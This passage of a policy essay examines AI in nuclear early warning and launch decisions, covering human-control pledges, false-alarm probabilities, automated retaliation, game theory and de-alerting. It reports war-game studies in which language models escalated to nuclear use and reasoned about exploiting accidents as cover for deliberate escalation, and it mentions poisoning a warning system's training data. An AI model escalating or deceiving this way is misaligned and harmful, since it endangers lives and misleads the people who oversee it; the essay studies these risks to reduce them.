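| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include the systems that detect an attack | None |
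| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | No | None; no published text |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 promises unusually broad. A missile warning informs a leader's decision, so the promises also cover the sensors and the officers who interpret their data. Biden and Xi promised less, because their affirmation that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers only the final choice.

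Section 1638 covers what happens after that choice. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its provision that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is one that a person has to take, so a launch should not follow merely because nobody stopped it. Under the section, AI also should not compromise the way crews confirm that an order is genuine. But Congress wrote the section as a statement of what "should" happen, and such statements rarely create duties that a court would enforce. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a Senate bill with firmer wording, which would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch. The bill would still allow the department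 to use AI in warning.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the widest scope. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

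The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep people in the decision, so a vote against the resolution does not mean that a government plans to remove them. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked differences in how those states manage their systems. The United States also objected to international regulation of AI more generally. Klare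 (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, because it feared "centralized control over a critical technology".

### Talks in 2026

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome document, so it added no joint commitment on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that AI may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear issues. India, which had abstained on the UN resolution, told a UN committee in October that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India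 Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings Institution researcher, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in the same article that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Information can also reach a government without reaching the officers who need it, as happened with the lost Norwegian notice of 1994.

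Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

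Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a joint declaration, in which they repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that it has no date, venue or agenda.

None of the commitments in the table gives outsiders a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have to examine secret software to check a promise about AI, and its owner could replace that software the next day. Even full access to the software would not show how meaningful human approval is in practice. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

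### What "human in the loop" leaves open

A system with a "human in the loop" normally cannot act until a person approves. A president who chooses a launch option and proves his or her identity with a code clearly meets this condition. But for approval to serve as a check, the person must also be able to judge that a warning is false, which takes evidence and time.

So far, officers well below the president have done most of the work of judging whether warnings are real. If software took over the early assessments, the president could become the first person to question a warning and would have only a few minutes to do it. The American and Chinese governments could make this change and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made.

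The false alarm of November 1979 shows how this could happen. Officers recognised the attack on their displays as false because working satellites and radars had detected nothing. Suppose the same test data appeared during a crisis, when an alarm from one source has about a 4 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose also that working satellites would miss an attack of that size only once in 1,000 times. If they detected nothing, the odds of a real attack would be divided by 1,000, leaving a probability of about 0.004 per cent.

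Suppose software merges all the data and shows the president a single confidence figure. Its designers expected an enemy to blind satellites, so when one source contradicts the others, the software discards it as faulty. That returns the probability to 4 per cent. The test data also reaches the software by two routes, because NORAD's computers have sent it to more than one command post. The software counts the two copies as independent reports, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the second would wrongly confirm the first, so the confidence figure rises to 98 per cent.

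| How the software treats the data | Calculated chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| It counts the lack of satellite detections as evidence | 0.004% |
| It ignores the satellites as faulty | 4% |
| It ignores the satellites and counts the false data twice | 98% |

The president sees only the last figure, which is above the 95 per cent launch threshold in the earlier example. Nothing on the screen shows that the satellites were working and had detected no missiles. The president can refuse but has no particular reason to, and people's tendency to defer to machines would make refusal less likely. If the president approves, a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised. It is less clear whether the government has broken the 2022 promise to keep humans involved in informing the decision, because it could argue that the technicians who monitor the software are enough.

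A single figure would have hidden useful clues in the other alarms too. In June 1980, displays at different command posts showed different numbers of missiles, and software that reconciled the numbers could have concealed the fault. Petrov could see the alarm's reliability rating, but he doubted it because he could also see how few missiles were reported and knew how the system worked.

A well-designed program would merge the data without these errors and arrive at 0.004 per cent, probably faster and more consistently than a frightened person. But a president who sees only the result cannot tell whether the program was well designed.

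### The case for using AI in warning

Better software might have prevented some of the alarms. A program trained to recognize sunlight on high clouds could have rejected the reflections that probably caused Oko's false alarm in 1983. Software that compared every radar track with announced launches could have identified the Norwegian rocket, if someone had entered Norway's notice of the launch.

Removing false alarms would also make the remaining alarms more credible. In the peacetime example, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors had a 27 per cent chance of being real. If better classification removed nine out of ten false alarms without missing any attacks, the chance would rise to 79 per cent. That would still be below the 95 per cent threshold for justifying a launch, but leaders would have to decide whether to launch far less often.

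Faster assessment could help even more. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, about 42 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved after three minutes, the time that a submarine attack might allow. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to about 18 per cent. For an ICBM attack with a 20-minute decision period, it would fall from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 90,000. The last figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the model assumes that officers resolve difficult alarms at the same steady rate as easy ones, but it is plausible that faster assessment would reduce the share.

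However, software cannot make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner. On Blair's timeline, the president may already be deliberating when the radar data arrives. AI could bring the first briefing forward by a few minutes, but the president would spend those minutes waiting for the radar data. That time would still be useful for consulting advisers or contacting the other government.

Leaders might lose the time saved by faster AI analysis if commanders came to expect an answer within one minute and planned to act on it within two. RSIS warns that rapid AI output can shorten the period for deliberation and diplomacy, and that an AI recommendation may look more objective than a human assessment.

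### Training on attacks that have never happened

An AI system learns from examples, but nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Developers can use data from test launches and space rockets, which show how a missile appears in sensor data. For a large attack, they have to rely on simulations, which reflect their assumptions about what an enemy would do.

The November 1979 simulation followed the pattern of all-out attack that American officers expected. An AI system trained on similar scenarios might therefore have classified it as a real attack with high confidence. It could also miss a real attack that followed a different plan.

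Testing has a similar gap. Developers could run the software on years of old sensor data to measure how often it raised false alarms, but a program that always reported "no attack" would pass this test perfectly. To find out whether the software would recognise an attack, they would again need simulations, perhaps the same kind they had used to train it. Because a more sensitive system produces more false alarms, they would have to balance false alarms against missed attacks, with real data only on the false alarms. RSIS cautions that good performance in simulated scenarios may not carry over to real operations.

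Like AI systems, human officers have never seen a nuclear attack and train on simulations. But Petrov could give reasons for his doubt that came from outside his training, such as his knowledge of the software's faults. An AI system might also flag an unfamiliar situation if its designers had built it to do so and had kept a person available to respond.

An enemy could exploit the lack of real examples of nuclear attack. RSIS describes how someone might tamper with training data so that a system ignored a particular threat. Operators would be unlikely to notice the change in ordinary use, because the system would keep correctly reporting that there was no attack until one came.

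## What is lost when AI agents carry out precommitted responses

An AI agent acts on its conclusions, whereas a system that only classifies sensor data leaves the response to someone else. If designers give an agent a precommitted response, what it does depends on the signal it reads, the test it applies, the response that follows, and whether anyone can revoke that response. The test could be a fixed number, such as a count of missiles, or the judgement of a trained model. In both cases, nobody reconsiders whether the response is a good idea before the agent carries it out.

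### One false signal

Consider an imaginary agent with this rule:

- **Signal:** the number of incoming missiles on NORAD's warning computers
- **Test:** more than 100 missiles for two minutes
- **Response:** launch the Minuteman force
- **Revocation:** none, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack ran for three minutes, so an agent precommitted to launch after two minutes of warning would have launched. The officers correctly rejected the warning after nearly six minutes, almost four minutes after the agent's launch.

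The agent would have ignored the best evidence, which was that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, because its rule did not include those sensors. Its designers could add them, but designers can include only the evidence they anticipate, and few in 1994 would have thought to include letters from the Norwegian foreign ministry.

Petrov distrusted the satellite alarm partly because its reliability rating was so high. An AI agent following a rule that tested the rating would have acted on it.

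Designers can weigh the consequences of a launch in advance by setting a threshold, but the right threshold can change. In the earlier example, putting enough missiles on hidden submarines raised a country's launch threshold from 67 to 95 per cent. An agent still using the old figure would launch on a crisis alarm with an 80 per cent chance of being real. Officers can also work from outdated assumptions, but someone can question those assumptions during the alarm.

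Finally, the agent leaves too little time for correction. Requiring more data before launch would help, and an agent that needed four minutes of data would not have launched during the November 1979 false alarm. But the alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted about half an hour, as long as an ICBM takes to arrive, so waiting would not have been enough without better evidence.

### Two agents that react to each other

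Suppose countries A and B each let an agent control the readiness of their nuclear forces. Each agent treats a rise in the other side's readiness as preparation for an attack and responds with a stronger step of its own. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Minute | What the agent reads | Is the reading accurate? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's computers report missiles | No | A's agent sends bombers into the air |
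| 2 | A's bombers have taken off | Yes | B's agent moves its mobile missiles out of their garages |
| 4 | B's missiles are moving | Yes | A's agent prepares its missile crews to launch |
| 6 | A's crews are preparing to launch | Yes | B's agent launches |

Only the first reading is false. B's agent never receives a false alarm, and requiring confirmation from two sensors would not stop it, because satellites and radio intercepts would both correctly show what A was doing. B does not know why A's bombers took off and could learn that only from A, which would first have to discover its own mistake.

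This is the "chain reaction" that journalists asked the Pentagon about in 1980. If people had an even chance of stopping the process at each of the four steps, it would end in a launch one time in 16. With these two agents, it would end in a launch every time. Each country could test its own agent thoroughly and still miss the danger, because it would not have the other country's agent to test against.

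### Retaliation after a misreading

Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more than cooperating in a single round, but players who expect to meet again can deter defection by punishing it.

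Suppose that two players both intend to cooperate, but each has a 1 per cent chance per round of mistaking the other's cooperation for defection. Under permanent retaliation, a player who sees one defection defects for ever. Cooperation therefore survives a round only if neither player makes a mistake, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The probability that it survives n rounds is 0.9801ⁿ, which falls below one-half at 35 rounds and is about 13 per cent at 100.

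Tit for tat is milder, because it only copies what the other player seemed to do in the previous round. But it also copies mistakes. If A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, A defects in the next round, B copies that in the round after, and the two take turns punishing each other. A second misreading may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so the average score is

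(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other's moves would do as well in the long run by tossing coins. Their long-run average is the same however rare the misreadings are, although it takes longer to reach when they are rarer. Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) found that tit for tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". His remedy was to forgive some defections unconditionally. The best-known version is generous tit for tat, which Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat* attributes to the biologists Nowak and Sigmund in 1992.

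The payoffs limit how generous a player can be. Let q be the chance of forgiving a defection. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points in the first round, by scoring 5 instead of 3. Unless forgiven, the opponent loses 3 points in the next round, by scoring 0 instead of 3. Defecting once does not pay if

3 × (1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

An opponent who always defects would average 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is no more than the 3 points from cooperation if q is at most one-half. The first limit is stricter, so a player can forgive about one defection in three without inviting exploitation. This calculation leaves out the small effect of noise on the limits and assumes that players care about later rounds as much as the present one.

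With that much forgiveness, each misreading leads to an average of only two defections before cooperation returns.

| Rule, with 1% misreading | After one misreading | Cooperative moves in the long run | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both players defect for ever | 0% | 1 |
| Tit for tat | The players take turns defecting until another misreading | 50% | 2.25 |
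| Generous tit for tat | Cooperation returns after two defections on average | 98% | 2.98 |

A player can also show contrition by accepting punishment for its own mistaken defection without retaliating. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, but that contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. However, they studied mistakes in carrying out a choice, where a player knows it did something unintended. An agent that acts on a false alarm believes the other side struck first, so it sees no reason for contrition until someone shows it the error.

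People who play these games also do well by being patient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran experiments with noise and found that successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection where cooperation was sustainable.

All these results depend on having another round. They apply fairly well to alerts, troop movements or cyberattacks, which the two sides can survive and reverse, but badly to a nuclear launch. A missile-warning agent that forgave one apparent attack in three would still launch on two out of three false alarms.

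### Why forgiveness can weaken deterrence

An economic model of cartels gives a reason to punish even when the other side is probably innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. The firms cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats by producing too much but also if demand is weak.

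In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all go back to the higher output they would choose without a cartel, which lowers everyone's profits. After a fixed time they resume cooperation. This threat makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm ever cheats. But weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they must raise output anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

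Green and Porter illustrate this with a cartel that checks prices weekly. In each normal week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel would have about one war a year and spend a fifth of its time punishing firms that had done nothing wrong. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

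An officer who decides not to retaliate after an alarm could undermine deterrence in the same way, but the effect depends on the officer's reasons. Suppose an automatic system would punish 90 per cent of real attacks and would also punish an innocent country 10 per cent of the time. Deterrence depends on the difference of 80 percentage points, because a country that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by not attacking.

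| Who reviews the alarm | Chance of punishment after an attack | Chance of punishment without an attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| An officer who forgives half of all alarms at random | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| An officer with other evidence, who rejects nine in 10 false alarms and one in 10 real ones | 81% | 1% | 80 points |

The officer who forgives at random halves the deterrent, while the officer with better evidence prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken punishments without weakening it. Green and Porter's result is therefore a reason not to ignore the signal, but it is not a reason to avoid looking for a better one.

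Cartels' punishments are also mild enough to repeat. A cartel can survive a price war every year. In related work, Porter found that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal times to make these wars rarer and shorter. A nuclear-armed state has far more reason to accept a somewhat weaker deterrent in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### Language models in war games

An agent built on a large language model would not have to follow such a simple rule, and researchers have begun to test how these models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that several early models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes another 2024 experiment, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts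 in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

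Payne also added accidents. When a side chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate escalation. A side could have admitted an accident in a public statement, but the models' recorded reasoning sometimes included plans to benefit from the confusion, for example by using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen extreme but more limited actions.

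One scenario resembled a false alarm. Its briefing reported that the opponent was about to launch a massive first strike, and warned that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, which is the failure critics fear. Claude began another game by standing its forces down, reasoning that flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Supporters of AI hope for this kind of doubt.

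Time limits also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, tests without time pressure may not show how an agent will act when it must decide before missiles land.

The high rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and the briefings described backing down as a disaster, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. There were few games and no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested. The models could also reconsider every turn, so the games only show how they act when they have discretion.

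### Five seconds in the 2010 flash crash

Financial markets offer evidence about automated systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share indices already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). According to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if 60,000 did, it would try to sell 5,400.

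High volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose computers were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program responded to this activity by selling faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. A later version of the study, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

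At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the exchange automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to rise. The original program kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51 p.m.

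The timing suggests that the pause helped, although one case cannot prove it. It did not resolve a second shortage of buyers, for individual shares, that began at about the same time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee later thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

The safeguard was itself a precommitted response that needed no human approval. Unlike the selling program, it responded to a dangerous gap in the orders rather than to trading volume, and it only paused trading, so a mistaken activation would have delayed traders by five seconds.

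### Racing to commit

AI agents could also create danger before any alarm by committing themselves too early. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how an agent that commits first can force others to adapt to it. Agents that understand this may rush to commit before thinking carefully, and their commitments may be disastrous in combination.

Suppose that two countries are in a dispute. If both stay flexible, each gets 2 points. If only one commits itself never to back down, it gets 3 and the other backs down and gets 1. If both commit, they go to war and each loses 100. Let p be the chance that the other side has also committed. Committing is better than staying flexible only if

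3(1 − p) − 100p > 2(1 − p) + p,

which requires p to be below about 1 per cent. Committing is therefore a good bet only for a country that is almost sure of being first. But that gives both countries a reason to hurry, and fast software makes it easier for each to believe it has won the race. An agent may even do better by not checking what the other side has done, since it would have to back down if it found a commitment already in place.

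An agent that commits to a response early also cannot act on what it learns later. In a missile-warning system, that could include a new kind of sensor fault or a change in the enemy's forces.

Commitment can also prevent wars. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treats the inability to make credible promises as one reason rational parties fight. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to trust each other's promises, but their threats would become more credible too. Both works are theoretical, and neither shows that existing AI systems race to commit. The secrecy of nuclear command systems would also make the helpful kind of commitment hard to arrange, because neither country would want the other to read its code.

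### An agent designed to doubt

The rigid agent in the November 1979 example is easy to criticise, but a better one could compare all the sensors, look for signs of a test, contact the other government and wait until the last moment when a launch was still possible. It would not panic or get tired at night, and it would apply the same standard on every shift. It would also have no fear of blame, which may have influenced the Russian radar crew in 1995. Software reading the Vincennes's own data might have recognised that the approaching aircraft was climbing.

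Programs can also learn to allow for accidents. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that plays the noisy prisoner's dilemma by modelling how the other player normally behaves. The program treats an isolated departure from that pattern as a probable accident and revises the model only if the new behaviour continues. This works well against players who follow consistent rules. It would be less reliable in a nuclear crisis, when governments do things they have never done before and the first departure from normal behaviour might be the attack.

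None of the war games or market studies compares a well-designed agent with trained warning officers, so the claim that an agent would do better is untested. The claim is plausible for faults that designers know about, since a program can check for them every time, but much less plausible for new faults. Petrov could use his knowledge of the software because nobody had limited what he was allowed to consider.

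An agent that can doubt a warning, and so wait, investigate and decline to fire, is no longer carrying out a fixed response, and an enemy might hope to persuade it not to retaliate. The cartel example suggests that this need not weaken deterrence if the agent declines only when it has good evidence of a mistake. But an enemy would then try to make a real attack look like a mistake, for example by imitating test data.

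### Human checks, independent checks and identical copies

Automated checks can be useful, as the flash crash showed, and people can cause false alarms without a machine error, as in the Hawaii alert of 2018. How well a check catches errors depends mostly on whether it tends to fail at the same time as the system it is checking.

In the earlier example, an officer accepted one false alarm in 10 as real, and a second officer with independent errors cut the rate to one in 100. If a second agent makes exactly the same errors as the first, the rate stays at one in 10.

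If five identical copies of one model receive the same data and instructions, they could all report an attack, and their agreement would look impressive but provide little more evidence than a single copy's report. Giving each copy different data would help, as it would with officers, but the copies would still share any mistakes they learned in training. Models from different companies might also share some of these mistakes if their developers used the same simulated attacks.

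A flaw in an AI model could affect every post that uses it on the same day, while a careless officer endangers one shift at one post. Officers with the same training also make similar mistakes, but they are not identical the way copies of a model are.

If two hostile countries used copies of the same model, an ambiguous event might look like an attack to both. Payne's games give mixed evidence on whether the copies would understand each other well enough to avoid a war. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude escalated so quickly that their game ended on the seventh turn. A game between two copies of Gemini lasted nine turns. Each model played itself only once, so the differences may be due to chance or to the scenario.

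A sufficiently independent machine could therefore do much of the work of detecting false alarms. But greater accuracy would not settle whether to fire back once an attack was certain. Supporters of automatic retaliation want to remove a person's freedom to refuse at that point, while others want to keep that freedom.

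## Ways to keep a check when time is short

Someone has to find out whether an attack is real before anyone can decide whether to fire back. Governments can make this easier by giving leaders more time, improving the evidence, limiting who may act on it and making the early steps reversible. Most of these measures weaken the threat of retaliation a little, and critics argue that some could make a mistaken launch more likely.

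### Taking launch on warning out of the war plans

If a country's war plans exclude launch on warning, its leaders don't consider a launch until warheads have exploded, which doesn't happen in a false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommended this change for the United States and argued that US submarines at sea make it safe.

The main objection to giving up the option of launching on warning is that it helps deter an attack. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) quotes an American policy document that says the United States does not rely on launching early, but that being able to do so "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes". The reply is that an attacker who expects retaliation from submarines gains little from destroying the silos. This reply is weaker for Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles.

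Science for Peace, a Canadian peace group, estimates that the risk of accidental war would fall by about half if one side gave up launch on warning, and that the risk from false warnings would be zero if both did. The first figure assumes that the two sides are equally likely to make the mistake. In a policy memo, Podvig suggested that the American posture might be the bigger problem. In a 2006 article, he explained that American officers trust their warning system and might not question a convincing false alarm. They also have more time than Russian officers to act on one. In most cases the United States would have confirmation from satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before impact. Russia might have it 15 to 17 minutes before, or only ten, which is too little for its peacetime procedures to rely on.

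The second figure assumes that leaders would keep their promise. Podvig points out that a political decision leaves the missiles able to launch, so leaders could reverse it within minutes if a warning looked serious enough. He makes the same criticism of a 1994 agreement in which the United States and Russia removed target data from their missiles.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making physical changes so that a missile takes longer to launch, such as storing its warhead separately. If preparation takes a day, nobody can fire the missile during a 30-minute alarm, even if they believe the warning is real.

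President George H. W. Bush took part of the American force off alert in the early 1990s, and neither the United States nor Russia now keeps its bombers on high alert. Podvig argues that submarines on patrol also count as de-alerted, although the Union of Concerned Scientists describes American submarines on patrol as on high alert. Further de-alerting would mainly affect land-based missiles. The armed forces of both countries have resisted it because it would change how they operate.

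Some proposals would leave about 500 warheads on alert on each side. Podvig modelled a first strike against such a force and found that fewer Russian missiles would survive than from the larger force of 2005. Russia would therefore have as much reason as before to launch on warning. It could reduce this danger by putting fewer warheads on each silo-based missile or keeping more submarines at sea, but Podvig thought its military was very unlikely to do either.

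### The race to restore readiness

The best-known objection to de-alerting is that countries in a crisis could race to put their missiles back on alert, which cannot happen if the missiles are already on alert. Suppose country A needs 12 hours to make its silo-based missiles ready and country B needs 24. If they start together, A will have 12 hours in which it can attack B's silos before B's missiles are ready to fire back. B therefore has a reason to start early, and A has a reason to start as soon as it suspects that B has. Each country's precautions would look like preparations for an attack.

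The value of winning the race depends on what forces the other country has outside its silos. Suppose B has 1,000 warheads and A can destroy 90 per cent of those in silos. If all 1,000 are in silos, B keeps 100. If 600 are on submarines that A cannot find, B keeps 640, and A gains much less by being first. The objection is therefore stronger for a country that relies on its silos.

The Union of Concerned Scientists would combine de-alerting with a change in war plans to rule out early launch, because a country that does not intend to launch early has no reason to race to restore its missiles to high alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the United States and Russia to coordinate the change and agree on how to confirm it, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says the United States should not wait for Russia.

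Podvig thinks the problem with taking missiles off alert is letting rivals confirm it, because a country can exploit a rival's low readiness only if it can observe that readiness. He proposes that each country keep its entire force off alert most of the time without revealing when. The missiles would return to alert regularly, so a potential attacker would always have to assume that they were ready. Secrecy would not make an accident more likely, since a missile that cannot launch is harmless whether or not foreigners can inspect it. Countries could also do this without a treaty.

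The weakness of Podvig's plan is that leaders would probably restore readiness in a crisis, when they are most likely to believe a false alarm. If foreign intelligence noticed the missiles being readied, the secrecy would make this look more threatening. Podvig acknowledges that engineers would need to develop new ways to de-alert missiles secretly.

Changing the war plans and physically delaying the missiles would each cover a weakness in the other. The new plans would reduce the motive for a race, and the delay would prevent leaders from abandoning those plans in the middle of an alarm. A race could still begin, but it would last hours or days, giving the two governments time to talk. That seems a better risk than having to judge a warning in minutes if a country has secure submarines, though the case is much weaker if it doesn't.

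### Announcing launches in advance

Advance notice of launches helps warning crews recognise when a real rocket is not an attack. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

The 1988 launch notification agreement has outlasted most other nuclear arrangements between the United States and Russia. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation* (2026) declared that neither side had any remaining obligations under New START when it expired in February. TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* quotes a Russian analyst who attributed the notices to that treaty, but they also rest on the 1988 agreement. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told RIA Novosti in March that the notification agreement was working. RT, a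 Russian state outlet, reported that the Foreign Ministry said in August that Russia still exchanged notices with the United States.

Other countries rely mainly on the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to give notice of missile and space launches. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) reports that the code has about 140 participants, including Russia, but not China, North Korea, Iran, Israel or Pakistan. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific after giving several countries only a few hours' notice.

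In a statement the following month, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Each notice would give the type of missile, launch area, launch window and planned trajectory (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). China rejected the statement, and Russia called it legally unfounded. The statement covers long-range missiles and rockets that carry satellites, but does not mention research rockets like the one launched from Norway in 1995.

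An attacker could use a launch notice as cover, but one announced test would not explain hundreds of missiles, or a missile on the wrong course. A more serious limitation is that notices help only when there is a real rocket. Of the four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, only the one in March 1980 concerned an actual missile launch. A notice could not have exposed the simulated attack, the faulty chip or the sunlight that probably misled the Soviet satellites. A notice also has to reach the radar crew, and Norway's letter never did.

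Direct contact could help with other kinds of false alarm. The Russian Foreign Ministry said in June 2026 that the hotlines with the United States still worked, according to the news site Moskva 24. WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* reports that in February the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. The Shenzhen declaration in November promised more talks on nuclear risks, but Putin acknowledged that it was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

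### Sharing and repairing warning systems

In 1998, the United States and Russia announced plans for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow to share information from their warning systems. They signed an agreement in 2000, but the centre never opened. If it had, a Russian officer with a suspicious radar track could have checked whether American sensors had detected the same thing.

Podvig thinks such a centre could cause confusion in a crisis. If Russian sensors reported an attack and the American data showed none, the Russians might conclude that the Americans were hiding it. He has the same worry about sensors placed beside another country's missile silos to confirm that nothing has launched, because a silent sensor could look like a sabotaged one. The data would still be useful for identifying a launch by a third country, or in calm periods when neither side expected deception. But reassurance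 from the suspected attacker is weak evidence, because a real attacker would also deny launching.

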